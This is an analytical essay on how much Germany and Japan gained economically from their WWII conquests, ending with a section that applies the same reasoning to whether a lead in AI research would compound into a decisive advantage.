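The 1943 figure is so high partly because recorded output was shrinking and left out a large black market. After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put the total at 111 percent of one year's prewar output, or about 27 percent a year over the occupation. They compare this with Germany's reparations after the First World War, which came to 83 percent of a year's output over nine years. Germany borrowed more abroad than it paid in those reparations.

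The levy on France was worth only what Germany could buy with it. In 1941 money came into the German account in Paris faster than officials could spend it, and in May Germany cut the levy to 300 million francs a day in exchange for French-owned shares in Polish and Balkan companies. After the invasion of the Soviet Union failed to bring a quick victory, Germany spent the balance rapidly, and in December 1942 it raised the levy to 500 million francs a day.

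Much of the money went to local firms for weapons, parts, clothing and construction. In *Paying for Hitler's War*, Scherner and White report that France and the Netherlands each delivered between a third and a half of their industrial output to Germany, while Denmark delivered about a tenth. By 1943 half of the French workforce worked for the German war effort, most of it in France.

Germany also brought foreign workers to its own factories and farms. Its civilian workforce fell from 39 million in 1939 to 29 million in 1944 as the army called men up, and more than 7 million foreigners filled most of the gap. At first the French among them were mainly prisoners of war. In 1942 Vichy offered to send three skilled workers for each prisoner released, and when too few volunteered it introduced conscription. By the autumn of 1943 nearly 1.4 million Frenchmen were in Germany, about 10 percent of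 the French labor force. German surveys rated their productivity at 80 to 100 percent of a German worker's. One estimate cited by Scherner and White values all foreign labor in Germany at about 10 percent of German war spending.

### Why developed countries may be easier to exploit

Liberman thinks repression works better in industrial societies than many scholars had assumed. Because people in modern countries are educated, organized and nationalistic, these scholars thought strikes, sabotage and the cost of policing would probably use up whatever a conqueror could take. Liberman calls this the quagmire view.

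Liberman argues that a rich country produces more above what its people need to survive, and that development gives a ruthless occupier more ways to force people to comply. A peasant can feed himself and hide his grain, but a city worker needs a wage and a ration card to eat, and whoever runs the factories and ration offices can withhold both. Factory owners and officials also have more to lose by refusing to cooperate, since their plants will close or Germans will take over their jobs. On this view, an occupier that is unwilling to use these powers will gain little, and Liberman thinks this is why Germany got so little from Belgium in the First World War.

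Germany governed western Europe with few of its own people. According to EHRI's *General Introduction Part II*, which compares the occupations of France, Belgium and the Netherlands, Germany lacked the staff and money to administer these countries directly, so it supervised their existing administrations. Each Dutch ministry had several dozen German supervisors, and nothing could go forward without their initials, but Dutch civil servants did the work (NL Times, 2023).

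Some French cooperation went beyond obedience. The governor of the Banque de France said that, purely as a banker, he would have called for an end to the payments, but he believed in reconciling France and Germany. Yves Bouthillier, Vichy's first finance minister, thought that a French government would treat the French less harshly than a German one would, and he hoped to secure France a place in the new European economy. A later version of the research on France, as summarized in the Wilson Quarterly (2008), concluded that Vichy's payments were probably about the most a conqueror can extract while leaving a state intact.

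Brooks (1999), in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*, objects that Liberman's sample is biased. It covers only cases in which the invader won and held enough territory to try to extract something, and whatever made a country easy to defeat may also have made it easy to exploit. France collapsed in six weeks, but Britain held out, and Brooks suspects that the British would have been much harder to exploit if Germany had conquered them.

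This is a good reason not to apply the 33 percent to an industrial country that Germany never occupied, but it does not change what Germany got from the countries it did occupy. It also does not show that the British would have resisted for long once a German official controlled their rations, since Norway fought for two months and still paid heavily.

### What limited the gains in the West

Later estimates agree that the occupied countries paid for a large part of the war, though a smaller part than their size would suggest. Hein Klemann, in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War*, summarizes a book he wrote with Sergei Kudryashov. The occupied countries contributed 93.6 billion marks by the end of 1944. Forced labor and unpaid booty bring the total to 118.2 billion, or 28.6 percent of the cost of Germany's war. Tooze puts their share at 25 percent.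 The historian Götz Aly has argued for 70 percent, but few economic historians accept so high a figure.

*The contribution of Occupied Europe to the German wartime economy* (Davie, 2019) shows that, measured by recorded trade, western Europe's net contribution in 1942 was only about 1 percent of German output. But the army paid no customs duty on its shipments and they don't appear in the statistics, and many goods never entered Germany at all. French companies poured concrete for coastal defenses in France, and Polish factories sent munitions directly to the eastern front. These omissions help explain why many older histories of the German war economy pay so little attention to the occupied countries. According to Scherner and White, countries under German occupation or influence produced or paid for a quarter to a third of Germany's munitions and war materials.

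Klemann's totals allow a rough check on Liberman's ratio. If 118.2 billion marks was 28.6 percent of the cost of the war, Germany raised the other 295 billion. Western Europe paid 75.6 billion from a prewar economy 86 percent as large as Germany's. At that rate, an economy of Germany's size would have paid 88 billion. That is 0.3 times what Germany raised at home, about half of Liberman's average of 0.63.

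Part of the difference comes from what the two calculations count. The German total includes spending from before western Europe surrendered. The western total leaves out booty and labor, and probably understates the French share because the official exchange rate undervalued the franc. But Klemann, unlike Liberman, does not subtract the cost of occupation. A conquered western economy was probably worth between a third and two-thirds as much to Germany as a German one of the same size, but the evidence is too rough for a much more precise estimate.

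Klemann thinks that Germany could have gained more, above all from France. The French contributed 955 marks per head, compared with 1,667 for the Dutch and 2,379 for the Norwegians. (Germany spent much of the Norwegian money on troops and fortifications in Norway, so its net gain there was smaller than the per-head figure.) If the French had paid at the Dutch rate, Germany would have received another 30 billion marks, and the occupied countries would have covered 36 percent of war costs.

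He blames the shortfall on French factories running out of coal and raw materials, not on sabotage. Nazi leaders were unwilling to send them supplies that German industry also wanted. This supports Liberman against the quagmire view, since resistance was not what held output down. In 1943, according to the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Die Bedeutung der besetzten Gebiete für die Rohstoffproduktion 1943* (2015), the occupied territories mined 22 percent of the hard coal and 32 percent of the iron ore produced in Germany and its conquests combined, but made only 12 percent of the steel. The steel figure is low partly because the statistics count annexed land as German, including Luxembourg and its steelworks.

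Tooze is more pessimistic about western Europe. He writes that economic activity in Belgium, the Netherlands and above all France collapsed in 1940 and never recovered. Before the war these countries had imported British coal, American oil and fodder from overseas. Once Germany occupied them, the British blockade cut them off too. Germany had gained factories and dairy herds but had to find fuel and feed for them, when it was already short of both. Hungry miners dug less coal, which reduced the output of steel and fertilizer.

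The French figures support him. Output in francs was 14 percent higher in 1943 than in 1939, but official prices had risen by 17 to 24 percent a year, which implies that real output had fallen to roughly 50 to 60 percent of its prewar level. Klemann also finds that legal economic activity in France fell by about half.

The Netherlands fared better. Dutch industry boomed on German orders until the autumn of 1941, and western Europe as a whole reached full employment that year for the first time since 1929. Klemann estimates that legal Dutch economic activity eventually fell by about a quarter, but total activity fell by only 14 percent because farmers and firms hid part of their output. In agriculture, the hidden share was 20 to 25 percent of production. This output kept people alive but did not go to Germany, so it shows the limits of German control as well as a healthier economy.

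German officials also worked against each other. Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler put in charge of foreign labor in 1942, wanted to bring workers to Germany. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, wanted many of them to stay in their own countries and fill his orders. According to Klemann, two men went into hiding for every one Sauckel's recruiters took from western Europe, so a local economy could lose three workers for each one Germany gained. Speer eventually protected some French factories from the labor draft.

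### What the East yielded

Hitler had expected to gain most from the Soviet Union, because it had the grain and oil that Germany lacked. A week after the invasion, he put Göring, who still ran the Four-Year Plan, in charge of exploiting the country. In the decree, quoted by Riedel (1973), Hitler told him to get the greatest possible use out of the stocks and productive capacity found there.

Germany had already been getting a good deal by trade. Under agreements signed in 1939, 1940 and 1941, the Soviet Union sold it food, fuel and ores, and Soviet railways carried rubber from East Asia that the blockade would otherwise have stopped. The approximate quantities compare as follows:

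| Material | Soviet deliveries, early 1940 to June 1941 | Yield of the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | 1.6 million tons | 9 million tons by March 1944, mostly for German forces in the East |
| Oil | 0.9 million tons | Almost nothing from the Caucasus |
| Manganese ore | 140,000 tons | Several hundred thousand tons, mainly from Nikopol in Ukraine |
| Coal | None to speak of; Germany sent coal to the Soviet Union | 4 million tons from the Donbas, which had mined more than 90 million in 1940 |

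In return for Soviet goods, Germany had to send machine tools, coal and weapons, including an unfinished heavy cruiser, and its own armed forces wanted many of the same things. By the summer of 1941, Germany was behind on its deliveries. But trade allowed it to get Ukrainian grain without having to garrison Ukraine.

The occupation collected about 3.4 million tons of grain a year, compared with a little over 1 million a year under the trade agreements before the invasion. But the army in the East consumed most of it, and the amount that reached Germany was probably no larger than before. Germany still benefited from feeding the army this way, since those soldiers would have had to eat wherever they were. The result nevertheless fell short of Hitler's promise that Ukraine would feed Germany.

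Manganese was the clearest success. Steelmakers need it, Germany had very little, and Nikopol had one of the largest deposits in the world. By 1943 the mines there were supplying most of Germany's needs. Hitler thought them so important that he kept troops in an exposed position around Nikopol until February 1944, against the advice of his generals.

Oil was the worst failure. Germany's summer offensive of 1942 aimed at the oilfields of the Caucasus, and a German general later testified that Hitler had said he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny. German troops reached Maikop on August 9, but the Soviets had plugged the wells and removed or wrecked the equipment. Germany had prepared a special brigade of several thousand oil workers, but it was short of drilling rigs, and there was little room for equipment on trains that also had to carry ammunition. By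 the end of the year the field was producing about 70 barrels a day, compared with about 50,000 before the war.

The Germans abandoned Maikop in January 1943 and never reached Grozny or the much larger fields at Baku. Even if they had repaired the wells, they would have had trouble moving the oil, because they had few tankers and did not control the Black Sea. Germany's main foreign supplier throughout was Romania, an ally that it paid for its oil.

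### Why the East yielded so little

By Klemann's figures, occupied western Europe contributed about 1,170 marks per head and eastern Europe about 90, a ratio of 13 to 1. Output per head had been only about twice as high in the West. A poorer country has less left over after feeding its people, so the gap in what Germany could take would have been wider than two to one, but hardly 13 to 1.

The figures for the East are too low because they leave out labor. By 1944, well over half of the foreigners working in Germany were Soviets or Poles, and these workers may have been the most valuable thing Germany took from the East. Germany rounded them up in streets and villages, housed them in barracks, marked their clothing, and made them work longer hours on less food.

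Much of the remaining gap came from the fighting. There was little fighting on land in Western Europe between June 1940 and June 1944, while armies moved back and forth across Ukraine and Russia every year. The Soviets evacuated more than 1,500 large factories in 1941. They flooded mines in the Donbas, drove away tractors and livestock, and blew up the dam on the Dnieper that had powered the region's industry. German engineers spent months pumping out mines before they could dig any coal, and in the meantime Germany had to send coal east to run the trains. When the German army retreated in 1943, it wrecked whatever it could not take.

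Transport limited what Germany could use. Soviet railways had a wider gauge, so German crews had to relay the track, and many German locomotives broke down in the first winter. Grain shipments to the west needed the same lines as the army's supplies. Partisans attacked the railways and took food from villages in the forests of Belarus and northern Ukraine, where German officials often dared to go only with an armed escort. These are extraction costs in Van Evera's sense, and they were high because the resources were spread over a huge area.

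German policy made the yield smaller still. Planners knew before the invasion that Ukraine no longer had the grain surplus it had exported before 1914, because growing Soviet cities now ate the grain. They intended to create a surplus by cutting off the cities' food supply. In May 1941 senior officials recorded that if Germany took what it needed, tens of millions of people would starve. The army could never seal off so many people, but it starved Leningrad, where around 800,000 civilians died, and it let prisoners of war die in open camps.

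About 2 million captured Soviet soldiers had died by early 1942. Most died from hunger, cold and disease, and others were shot. By then Germany was so short of labor that it was beginning to deport Soviet civilians to work in its factories. German units also murdered Jewish craftsmen on whom army workshops depended, sometimes over the objections of the officers who ran the workshops.

Ideology as well as bad management contributed to these deaths. Under the theory of living space, the land was valuable and most of the people on it were a burden. An official who accepted this would not have seen the loss of their labor as a drawback, at least until the war turned against Germany. German leaders had also planned to shut down much of Ukraine's industry and keep the region agricultural. They reversed this in 1942 and began to repair mines and steelworks, but the Red Army retook the Donbas the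 following year.

According to Klemann, eastern Europe lost 14 percent of its prewar population in the war and western Europe 1.3 percent. Among civilians who were not Jewish, the losses were 6.7 percent in the east and 0.6 percent in the west. He attributes most of these civilian deaths to economic hardship under the occupation, but that hardship included a good deal of deliberate starvation.

The contrast between East and West fits Liberman's theory that developed countries are easier to exploit, but is a weak test of it, because the East was both poorer and a battlefield whose people Germany meant to starve or expel. The Czech lands help separate these causes. The Czechs were Slavs, whom the Nazis considered inferior, but they lived far from the front and made good machinery. Germany gave them higher official rations than anyone else in occupied Europe to keep them working.

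Klemann concludes from this that Nazi racism mattered less than combat and the quality of what a country produced. That may be true of how Germany treated Czech workers, but it cannot be true of Czechoslovakia's Jews, who by his own count made up 277,000 of the country's 365,000 war dead.

### How far Van Evera's verdict reaches

Van Evera cites Germany's gains as evidence that mid-twentieth-century industry was highly cumulative, as people at the time believed. Even on the lower estimates, he is right about western Europe and the Czech lands. The gains also helped Germany attack its next target, which makes a resource cumulative rather than merely profitable. Scherner and White cite research showing that a considerable share of the French levy paid for the war in the East rather than for the occupation of France, so the French were helping to finance the conquest of Ukraine.

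This conclusion applies to industry, not to the farmland and oilfields that were supposed to make Germany safe from blockade. It also depends on the kind of industry. Speer's officials could inspect a steel mill, count its output and replace most of the workers who refused to come in. Finally, it depends on the occupier being willing to starve, deport and shoot people.

Liberman leaves out the cost of winning the war and the responses of other states. As Brooks points out, Liberman readily admits that conquest usually does not pay once these are included. For Germany, those responses included the coalition that had formed against it by the end of 1941. Liberman also leaves out the benefit that France no longer built tanks and aircraft for use against Germany after June 1940.

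Occhino and colleagues calculate that the payments to Germany cost France the equivalent of 16 percent of its consumption for twenty years. The occupation of France lasted only four years, ending in the summer of 1944, so nobody can tell how long Germany could have kept extracting at that rate. Germany could take some things only once, such as stocks of metal and the central banks' gold. French factories were also wearing out, and Vichy's taxes and wage controls gave people little reason to work harder.

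## How much did Japan gain from its empire?

Japan conquered poorer countries than Germany did, but held some of them much longer. When it attacked Pearl Harbor, it had ruled Taiwan for 46 years, Korea for 31 and Manchuria for about ten, and had occupied the main cities of North China for four. Japan took Southeast Asia last. The region had the oil Japan most needed, but Japan held the oilfields for only about three and a half years. Japan's gains from each conquest depended largely on how long it had to develop the territory and how far the products had to travel by sea.

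### Korea and Taiwan

Liberman argues that Japan's older colonies made it stronger. In a chapter excerpted in Perlego's *Japanese Empire*, he points out that Taiwan, Korea and Manchuria had almost no industry when Japan took them, so Japan had to build it before it could use it. As evidence that this worked, he says that the colonies industrialized fast, that much of the new industry appears to have been efficient even though Japan built it hastily and for self-sufficiency, and that modernization did not lead to effective resistance.

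Output in Korea and Taiwan grew by about 4 percent a year between the early 1910s and the late 1930s, slightly faster than in Japan. At first, most of the growth came from rice and sugar. In the 1930s, Japanese firms dammed rivers in northern Korea and used the cheap electricity to make fertilizer and explosives at Hungnam, one of the largest chemical works in the world.

Japan spent little on policing its colonies. In the early 1920s it had about 20,000 police in Korea, many of them Korean, or one for every 850 people. It also kept two army divisions there. Huge crowds had demonstrated for independence in 1919, and Japanese forces killed hundreds by the official count and thousands by Korean counts. After that, most armed resistance moved across the border into Manchuria. In Taiwan, the police held groups of households responsible for one another's conduct.

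A colony's economy can grow quickly without making the ruling country richer. The economic historian Mitsuhiko Kimura finds poor support for the belief, held by many Japanese historians, that Korea was very profitable for Japan. The Japanese government subsidized the colonial government in most years and paid for the garrison. Cheap Korean rice helped Japanese city workers but hurt Japanese farmers, whose complaints led the government in 1934 to abandon its program for raising Korea's rice harvest.

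Anne Booth's *Did It Really Help to be a Japanese Colony?* (2007) compares Korea and Taiwan with the British, French, Dutch and American colonies in Southeast Asia, and challenges the view that Japanese rule was exceptionally good for growth. Output per head grew fastest in Taiwan between 1913 and 1929, but it also grew in most other Asian colonies, so some of the growth might have happened under another ruler. This weakens Liberman's first point more than his third, because Japan could use what the colonies produced regardless of what had caused the growth.

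The colonies mattered most as a source of food. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The War Against Japanese Transportation 1941-1945* (1947) estimates that before the war Japan got 20 percent of its calories from overseas, including its colonies. Most of the imported rice came from Korea and Taiwan. Part of this surplus came from Koreans eating less rice. Official figures show that their consumption per head fell by more than a third between the 1910s and the mid-1930s. The supply was also unreliable. A drought in 1939 left Korea with little rice to send, and Japan had to buy more from Southeast Asia, just as its interest in taking that region was growing.

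According to Times Higher Education, Liberman estimates that, overall, a resentful vassal state is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally. That seems plausible for Korea by the 1940s. Korea supplied food, metals, chemicals and labor, and more than 200,000 Koreans served in the Japanese armed forces, about half of them as civilian workers. But Japan did not draft Korean soldiers until 1944, after more than thirty years of rule.

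### Manchukuo and North China

Japan invested roughly 6 billion yen in Manchukuo between 1932 and 1941, equal to about 15 percent of Japan's national output in 1940. This comparison understates the real burden because prices were lower in the early 1930s.

Manchukuo missed the targets of its five-year plan but still grew rapidly, and its pig iron output more than doubled in five years. But much of what it produced stayed there. In 1941 it sent Japan roughly half a million tons of pig iron, about a tenth of what Japan smelted at home. Manchukuo's new ironworks, power stations and railways burned so much coal that shipments to Japan fell even as the mines produced more.

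Japan's steelworks gained a great deal from the coking coal and iron ore of mainland Asia. Japanese coal made poor coke unless steelmakers mixed it with stronger coal from the continent. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946) estimates that Japan could have sustained at most 1.5 million tons of ingot steel a year from domestic materials alone. It made 7.8 million tons in 1943. About four-fifths of its steel therefore depended on coal and ore from outside the home islands, and by then most of these came from Korea, Manchukuo and China. This is good evidence that the nearer conquests helped Japan fight.

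However, the same figures exaggerate what Japan gained by conquest, because it had previously bought much of its ore and scrap abroad. The war in China was a major cause of the American embargo, so Chinese coal and ore partly replaced materials that Japan had lost by invading China. Even with these supplies, Japan made only 5.9 million tons of steel in 1944, though its furnaces could have made 13.6 million with good materials.

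Japan had trouble shipping even ore from the mainland. Statista's *Iron ore production in selected Asian countries from 1900 to 1945* shows Chinese output rising from 7.8 million tons in 1941 to a peak of 10.2 million in 1943, though the Chinese figures are marked as uncertain. Japan shipped a good deal of this ore down the Yangtze from the Daye mines. In mid-1943 American aircraft based in China began attacking the river traffic, and large ships stopped sailing upstream of Nanjing in daylight. Within about three months Japan had lost all it had gained by increasing these shipments. By 1945 China's output had fallen to 0.4 million tons.

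### The yen bloc

Japan, its colonies, Manchukuo and occupied China formed a yen bloc, in which the other currencies were tied to the yen. A firm in Osaka that sold a pump to a Manchurian mine was paid in yen, but Japan needed dollars to buy American oil and machine tools. By 1939 about half of Japan's exports went to the bloc and earned no foreign currency.

These exports also used up foreign currency, because Japanese factories made them partly from imported materials. Suppose, with invented figures, that a machine sells for 100 yen and contains 30 yen worth of American metal. If Japan sells it to a country outside the bloc, it gains 70 yen in foreign currency after paying for the metal. If it sends the machine to Manchukuo, it loses 30. If the machine then helps a mine send Japan ore that would otherwise have cost 10 yen a year in foreign currency, Japan recovers its 30 yen after three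 years, but it takes ten years to match what it would have gained by selling the machine elsewhere.

Because of tariffs, Japan could not have sold all the machines elsewhere, so the real delay would have been between three and ten years. Japan's heavy investment in Manchukuo began in 1937, four years before the 1941 asset freeze cut off its dollar trade. By then, many of the new mines and plants had not yet saved as much foreign currency as they had cost.

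Inflation made the problem worse. In occupied China, Japanese-backed banks printed money to pay for the army. Prices there rose faster than in Japan, but the exchange rate stayed fixed, so exporters could earn more yen by selling cloth in Tianjin than in New York. In September 1939 the Japanese government restricted exports to the bloc because the empire was absorbing goods that could have earned dollars. Growth inside the bloc gave Japan more coal and iron but left it less able to pay for oil and machinery from outside.

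### The oil at Daqing

Before the Pacific war, Japan already controlled a huge oilfield in northern Manchuria without knowing it. Chinese drillers discovered the field in September 1959 and named it Daqing. By 1963 it was producing about 4.4 million tons a year, or 32 million barrels, somewhat more than Japan's annual consumption before the war.

The Japanese looked for oil in several parts of Manchuria, including Jalainur near the Soviet border and Fuxin in the south, but not at Daqing. Most geologists of the time expected large oilfields to be in rocks formed under the sea, but Daqing's oil came from the bed of an ancient lake. It lay about a kilometer down, with little at the surface to attract attention.

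If Japanese geologists had found the field by the mid-1930s, Japan probably could have exploited it. American rigs could drill deep enough, and Japan was still free to buy them. The crude was waxy and would have needed heating to keep it flowing through the Manchurian winter, but China did this in the early 1960s with fairly simple equipment and a lot of labor. China took four years to reach 32 million barrels a year. At the same pace, a discovery in 1935 could have met most of Japan's needs by 1939, while one in 1940 would have come too late to affect the decision to attack the United States.

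The oil would also have been easier to bring home than oil from the Indies. Trains could have carried it to ports in Manchuria or Korea, leaving only a short sea crossing. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Japanese ships could still sail fairly safely in the Yellow Sea and the Sea of Japan at the start of 1945.

Manchuria was even richer in resources than the total war officers had believed, but nobody had found its oil field. If Japan had found it, the navy would have had much less reason to seize the Dutch East Indies in 1941. Japan would still have needed better refineries to make enough aviation fuel, and the field would not have supplied rubber or bauxite.

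### Oil from Southeast Asia

Japan captured the southern oilfields more easily than its planners had expected. It overran the Philippines, Malaya and the Indies within months, and fewer than 15,000 of its soldiers were killed. In *Oil & War*, Goralski and Freeburg put the capacity of the captured fields at 116,000 barrels a day, or about 42 million a year, enough to make Japan self-sufficient in oil.

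The Dutch and British had tried to wreck the wells before they left, so Japan needed specialists to repair them. On May 8, 1942, the American submarine Grenadier sank the liner Taiyo Maru, which was carrying hundreds of oil experts south, and 780 of them drowned. This delayed repairs, but production recovered strongly the next year:

| Year | Oil produced in the captured region | Oil that reached Japan | Share that reached Japan (percent) |
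|---|---|---|---|
| 1940, before the conquest | 65 | – | – |
| 1942 | 26 | 10.5 | 40 |
| 1943 | 50 | 14.5 | 29 |
| 1944 | 37 | 5.0 | 13 |
| 1945 | 7 | Almost none | – |

(Approximate figures, in millions of barrels. Monthly estimates suggest a somewhat higher total for shipments in 1943.)

In three years Japan brought home about 30 million barrels of oil from Southeast Asia, less than the 43 million it had in storage when the war began. Its leaders had expected 28.5 million barrels in 1944 alone but received about a sixth of that.

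Some of the oil that never reached Japan was still useful. Warships refueled at Singapore, and in 1944 the main fleet moved to waters near Borneo to be close to its fuel supply. At times its ships burned unrefined Borneo crude, which gave off explosive vapor and made them more likely to blow up when damaged. But the refineries had products that nobody could collect, so they burned some and pumped some back into the ground.

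Tanker losses only partly explain the decline in shipments. Monthly oil imports fell from a peak of 1.75 million barrels in August 1943 to less than 300,000 in October and November 1944. Yet the United States Strategic Bombing Survey finds that Japan had 837,000 tons of tankers at the start of 1944 and still had about 800,000 in working order that December. New construction and converted cargo ships had replaced most of the losses.

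The tankers were making fewer trips because they had to wait for convoys to form and then travel at the speed of the slowest ship. By the summer of 1944 the convoys were moving slowly along the Chinese coast and anchoring at night to avoid submarines, and the voyage to Singapore took more than three weeks each way. That autumn, the fighting in the Philippines disrupted the convoys, and submarines and carrier aircraft sank 350,000 tons of tankers in four months. Oil shipments from the south had ended by April 1945.

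### The shortage of ships

Japan did not have enough merchant ships for its new empire even before the Allies began sinking them. In 1937 its own ships carried only 54 percent of its foreign trade, and foreign ships carried the rest. Japan lost the use of those foreign ships in the war and captured only 823,000 tons to replace them.

Japan began the war with about 6 million tons of shipping. The army and navy took 4.1 million to carry troops and supplies, which left 1.9 million for everything else. Planners expected the military to return many of its ships once the conquests were complete, but the long fight for Guadalcanal, which began in August 1942, kept them at the front. The army, the navy and the civilian authorities ran separate fleets, so a ship might sail home empty from a port where cargo was waiting and pass another going out empty to collect it.

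The Allies and accidents sank or disabled 8.9 million of the 10.1 million tons of shipping that Japan had at the start of the war or added during it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey attributes 55 percent of these losses to submarines, 31 percent to aircraft and 9 percent to mines. The survey mainly studied air attack, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the role of submarines. In the last months of the war, each surviving ship also carried 43 percent less freight because of convoys and detours.

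Japan's imports of sixteen bulk goods, including coal, ore and rice, fell from 20 million tons in 1941 to 10 million in 1944, and to 2.7 million in the first half of 1945. In April 1945, Japan decided to use nearly all its remaining shipping for food and salt.

Japan got much less iron ore from Malaya after conquering it than it had through trade. Before the war, Japanese companies ran mines in British Malaya and shipped nearly 2 million tons of ore a year to Japan. According to Statista, output was 747,000 tons in 1942, after Japan took the country, and 59,000 tons in 1943. The supply shrank because Japan could not spare the ships to carry low-value ore that far.

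Southern bauxite did much more for Japan. Imports peaked in 1943, and the aluminum made from them helped aircraft factories raise output from about 700 planes a month in the summer of 1942 to 2,572 in September 1944. But bauxite imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944 to 30,000 in the third. Fuel was running out too, so Japan had to cut pilot training, and many of the new planes went to poorly trained pilots.

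Japan might have gained more if it had prepared better to protect its shipping. It began the war with unarmed merchant ships and few escorts, and its officers had not expected a heavy submarine campaign. But it also benefited from American mistakes. The Americans did not specifically order their submarines to hunt tankers until 1944, and according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an earlier start could have made the fuel shortage acute by the end of 1943. Better escorts would also have required steel. By 1944 shipbuilding, including warships, was using 35 percent of Japan's steel, and much of the steel made from imported ore therefore went to replace ships.

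### Forced labor, famine and the army in China

Japan shifted the burden of its shortages onto the people it conquered. It brought in about 700,000 Koreans to work in Japanese mines, factories and building sites, first through recruiters and later by conscription. Millions of Chinese worked in Manchukuo, many of them by force. The Japanese military also coerced or deceived tens of thousands of women, many of them Korean, into sexual slavery in its brothels.

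The occupation authorities on Java conscripted millions of laborers, often for short periods near home. They sent more than 200,000 overseas, and fewer than a third are known to have returned. Some worked on the railway between Thailand and Burma, which Japan built in 1942–1943 because the sea route to Burma was too dangerous. About 12,000 Allied prisoners and perhaps 90,000 Asian laborers died building it.

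The conquest also broke up the trade that had fed Southeast Asia. The region had sold the world more than a million tons of rubber a year, far more than Japan could use, and many plantation workers had bought imported rice with their wages. Losing this rubber hurt the Allies, but the United States soon built a synthetic rubber industry to replace most of its lost supply.

By 1944 famine had struck Java and northern Vietnam. By one estimate, about 2.4 million people died on Java, and estimates for Vietnam range from several hundred thousand to 2 million. In Vietnam, bad weather damaged the northern harvest while Japanese and French officials kept demanding rice. The south had a surplus, but American attacks on railways and coastal ships made it hard to send rice north, and power stations in Saigon burned grain for fuel.

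China required far more soldiers than Japan's other conquests. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, Japan deployed 1.1 million troops there, of whom 103,000 died in combat. It sent 668,000 to the Pacific islands, including the Philippines. The cost of keeping so many troops in China would have left little or no net gain.

Japan could not have used all these men against the Americans, because it lacked the ships to carry and supply them. But they could have worked in Japan's mines, farms and factories, which were badly short of workers, and they used up fuel, food and ammunition where they were stationed.

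In April 1944 the Japanese army sent about half a million men on a new offensive through central and southern China. It wanted to destroy American airfields and open a land route from Korea to Indochina. Japan had conquered the south for its materials, and it needed the land route to transport them because the sea route was failing. The troops captured many of the airfields and linked up the route by early 1945, but Japan had too few trains and too little control over the line to bring home much of what it needed.

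### Which conquests made Japan stronger?

Korea and Taiwan gave Japan the most relative to the effort of holding them. Both were close, their garrisons were small, and Japan had decades to build railways, irrigation and factories there. It is doubtful whether they made Japan richer, but by the 1940s they supplied food, labor and industrial goods that Japan could use in a war.

Manchukuo might have become as useful if Japan had stayed at peace. Liberman accepts that developing a poor country is profitable only if the conqueror has enough time, and Japan had less than fourteen years in Manchukuo. The Soviet Union invaded in August 1945 and carried off much of the industrial equipment, so some of Japan's investment strengthened an enemy. In North China, the mines near the railways and ports were valuable, but taking them meant a war that cost more than the mines were worth.

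The southern conquests added to Japan's ability to wage war for about two years, from mid-1942 to mid-1944. Their oil and bauxite let Japan build and fuel ships and aircraft that it otherwise could not have. After that, Japan was using ships, steel and fuel on routes that brought back less and less. Even the good years look like a gain only if one takes the war with the United States as given, and Japan had started that war largely to get the oil.

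## Does a lead in AI build on itself as conquest was expected to?

Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) expect a lead in it to build on itself, as German and Japanese planners expected of conquest, with each gain supplying the means to make the next. On this winner-take-all view, the first company or country to reach a certain level of AI gains a lead that others cannot close. That level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match competent people at every kind of mental work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The lead would be a decisive strategic advantage, large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

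Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that if AI progress suddenly accelerates, "a lead of mere months could be decisive" (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). Also in 2024, a commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China recommended building AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

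The view combines three claims:

- AI speeds up AI research, so a lead grows.
- The lead converts into military or economic dominance.
- The losers cannot catch up.

Someone can accept one of these and reject the others. Each also has a rough counterpart in the theory of conquest:

| Claim about AI | Counterpart in conquest |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Whether a resource's utility exceeds its extraction cost |
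| A lead converts into dominance | The transfer discount, or how much power disappears when a resource changes hands |
| The losers cannot catch up | Balancing, or how strongly other states respond |

### AI that speeds up AI research

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe how a lead in AI might build on itself. They imagine an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its owner makes 10,000 copies, which together work as fast as a million people, and the copies design the next generation of AI. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that even if this made progress only ten times faster, rather than a million, a decade of AI development would fit into a year, and that the first country to achieve this might keep its advantage for years or indefinitely.

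Whether such a process speeds up depends on a comparison much like the one between utility and extraction cost. A model's utility is how much it speeds up work on the next one. The counterpart to extraction cost is the chips, electricity and staff time needed to use the model. The research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one generation of AI takes 12 months to develop and each later generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before. If each generation also doubles the speed of research, the next will take 9 months and the one after that less than 7. If each generation makes research only 1.2 times as fast, the next will take 15 months and the one after that almost 19. AI speeds up research in both cases, but progress accelerates only if research speed grows faster than the work required.

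Even accelerating progress does not necessarily lengthen a lead. Amadori and colleagues summarize the winner-take-all argument as holding that, once AI automates research, any gap between the leader and the rest can only grow. This may be true of the gap in capability without being true of the gap in time. Suppose a follower travels the same path as the leader, six months later:

| Leader's pace over the past six months | Follower's delay (months) | Gap in capability (months of progress at the old pace) |
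|---|---|---|
| The old pace | 6 | 6 |
| Twice the old pace | 6 | 12 |
| Ten times the old pace | 6 | 60 |

If progress runs at ten times the old pace, a six-month lag amounts to five years of ordinary progress, which could matter a great deal in a war. But the follower still reaches the leader's present position in six months, and catches up if progress levels off. The lag would grow only if AI helped the leader more than equally good AI later helped the follower.

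*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a race between two countries, also starts with a follower six months behind. Its baseline assumes that the dangerous period ends for both countries when one of them reaches the final level of AI, for example because the winner intervenes. This assumption is convenient in a model, but it takes for granted much of what supporters of the winner-take-all view have to prove.

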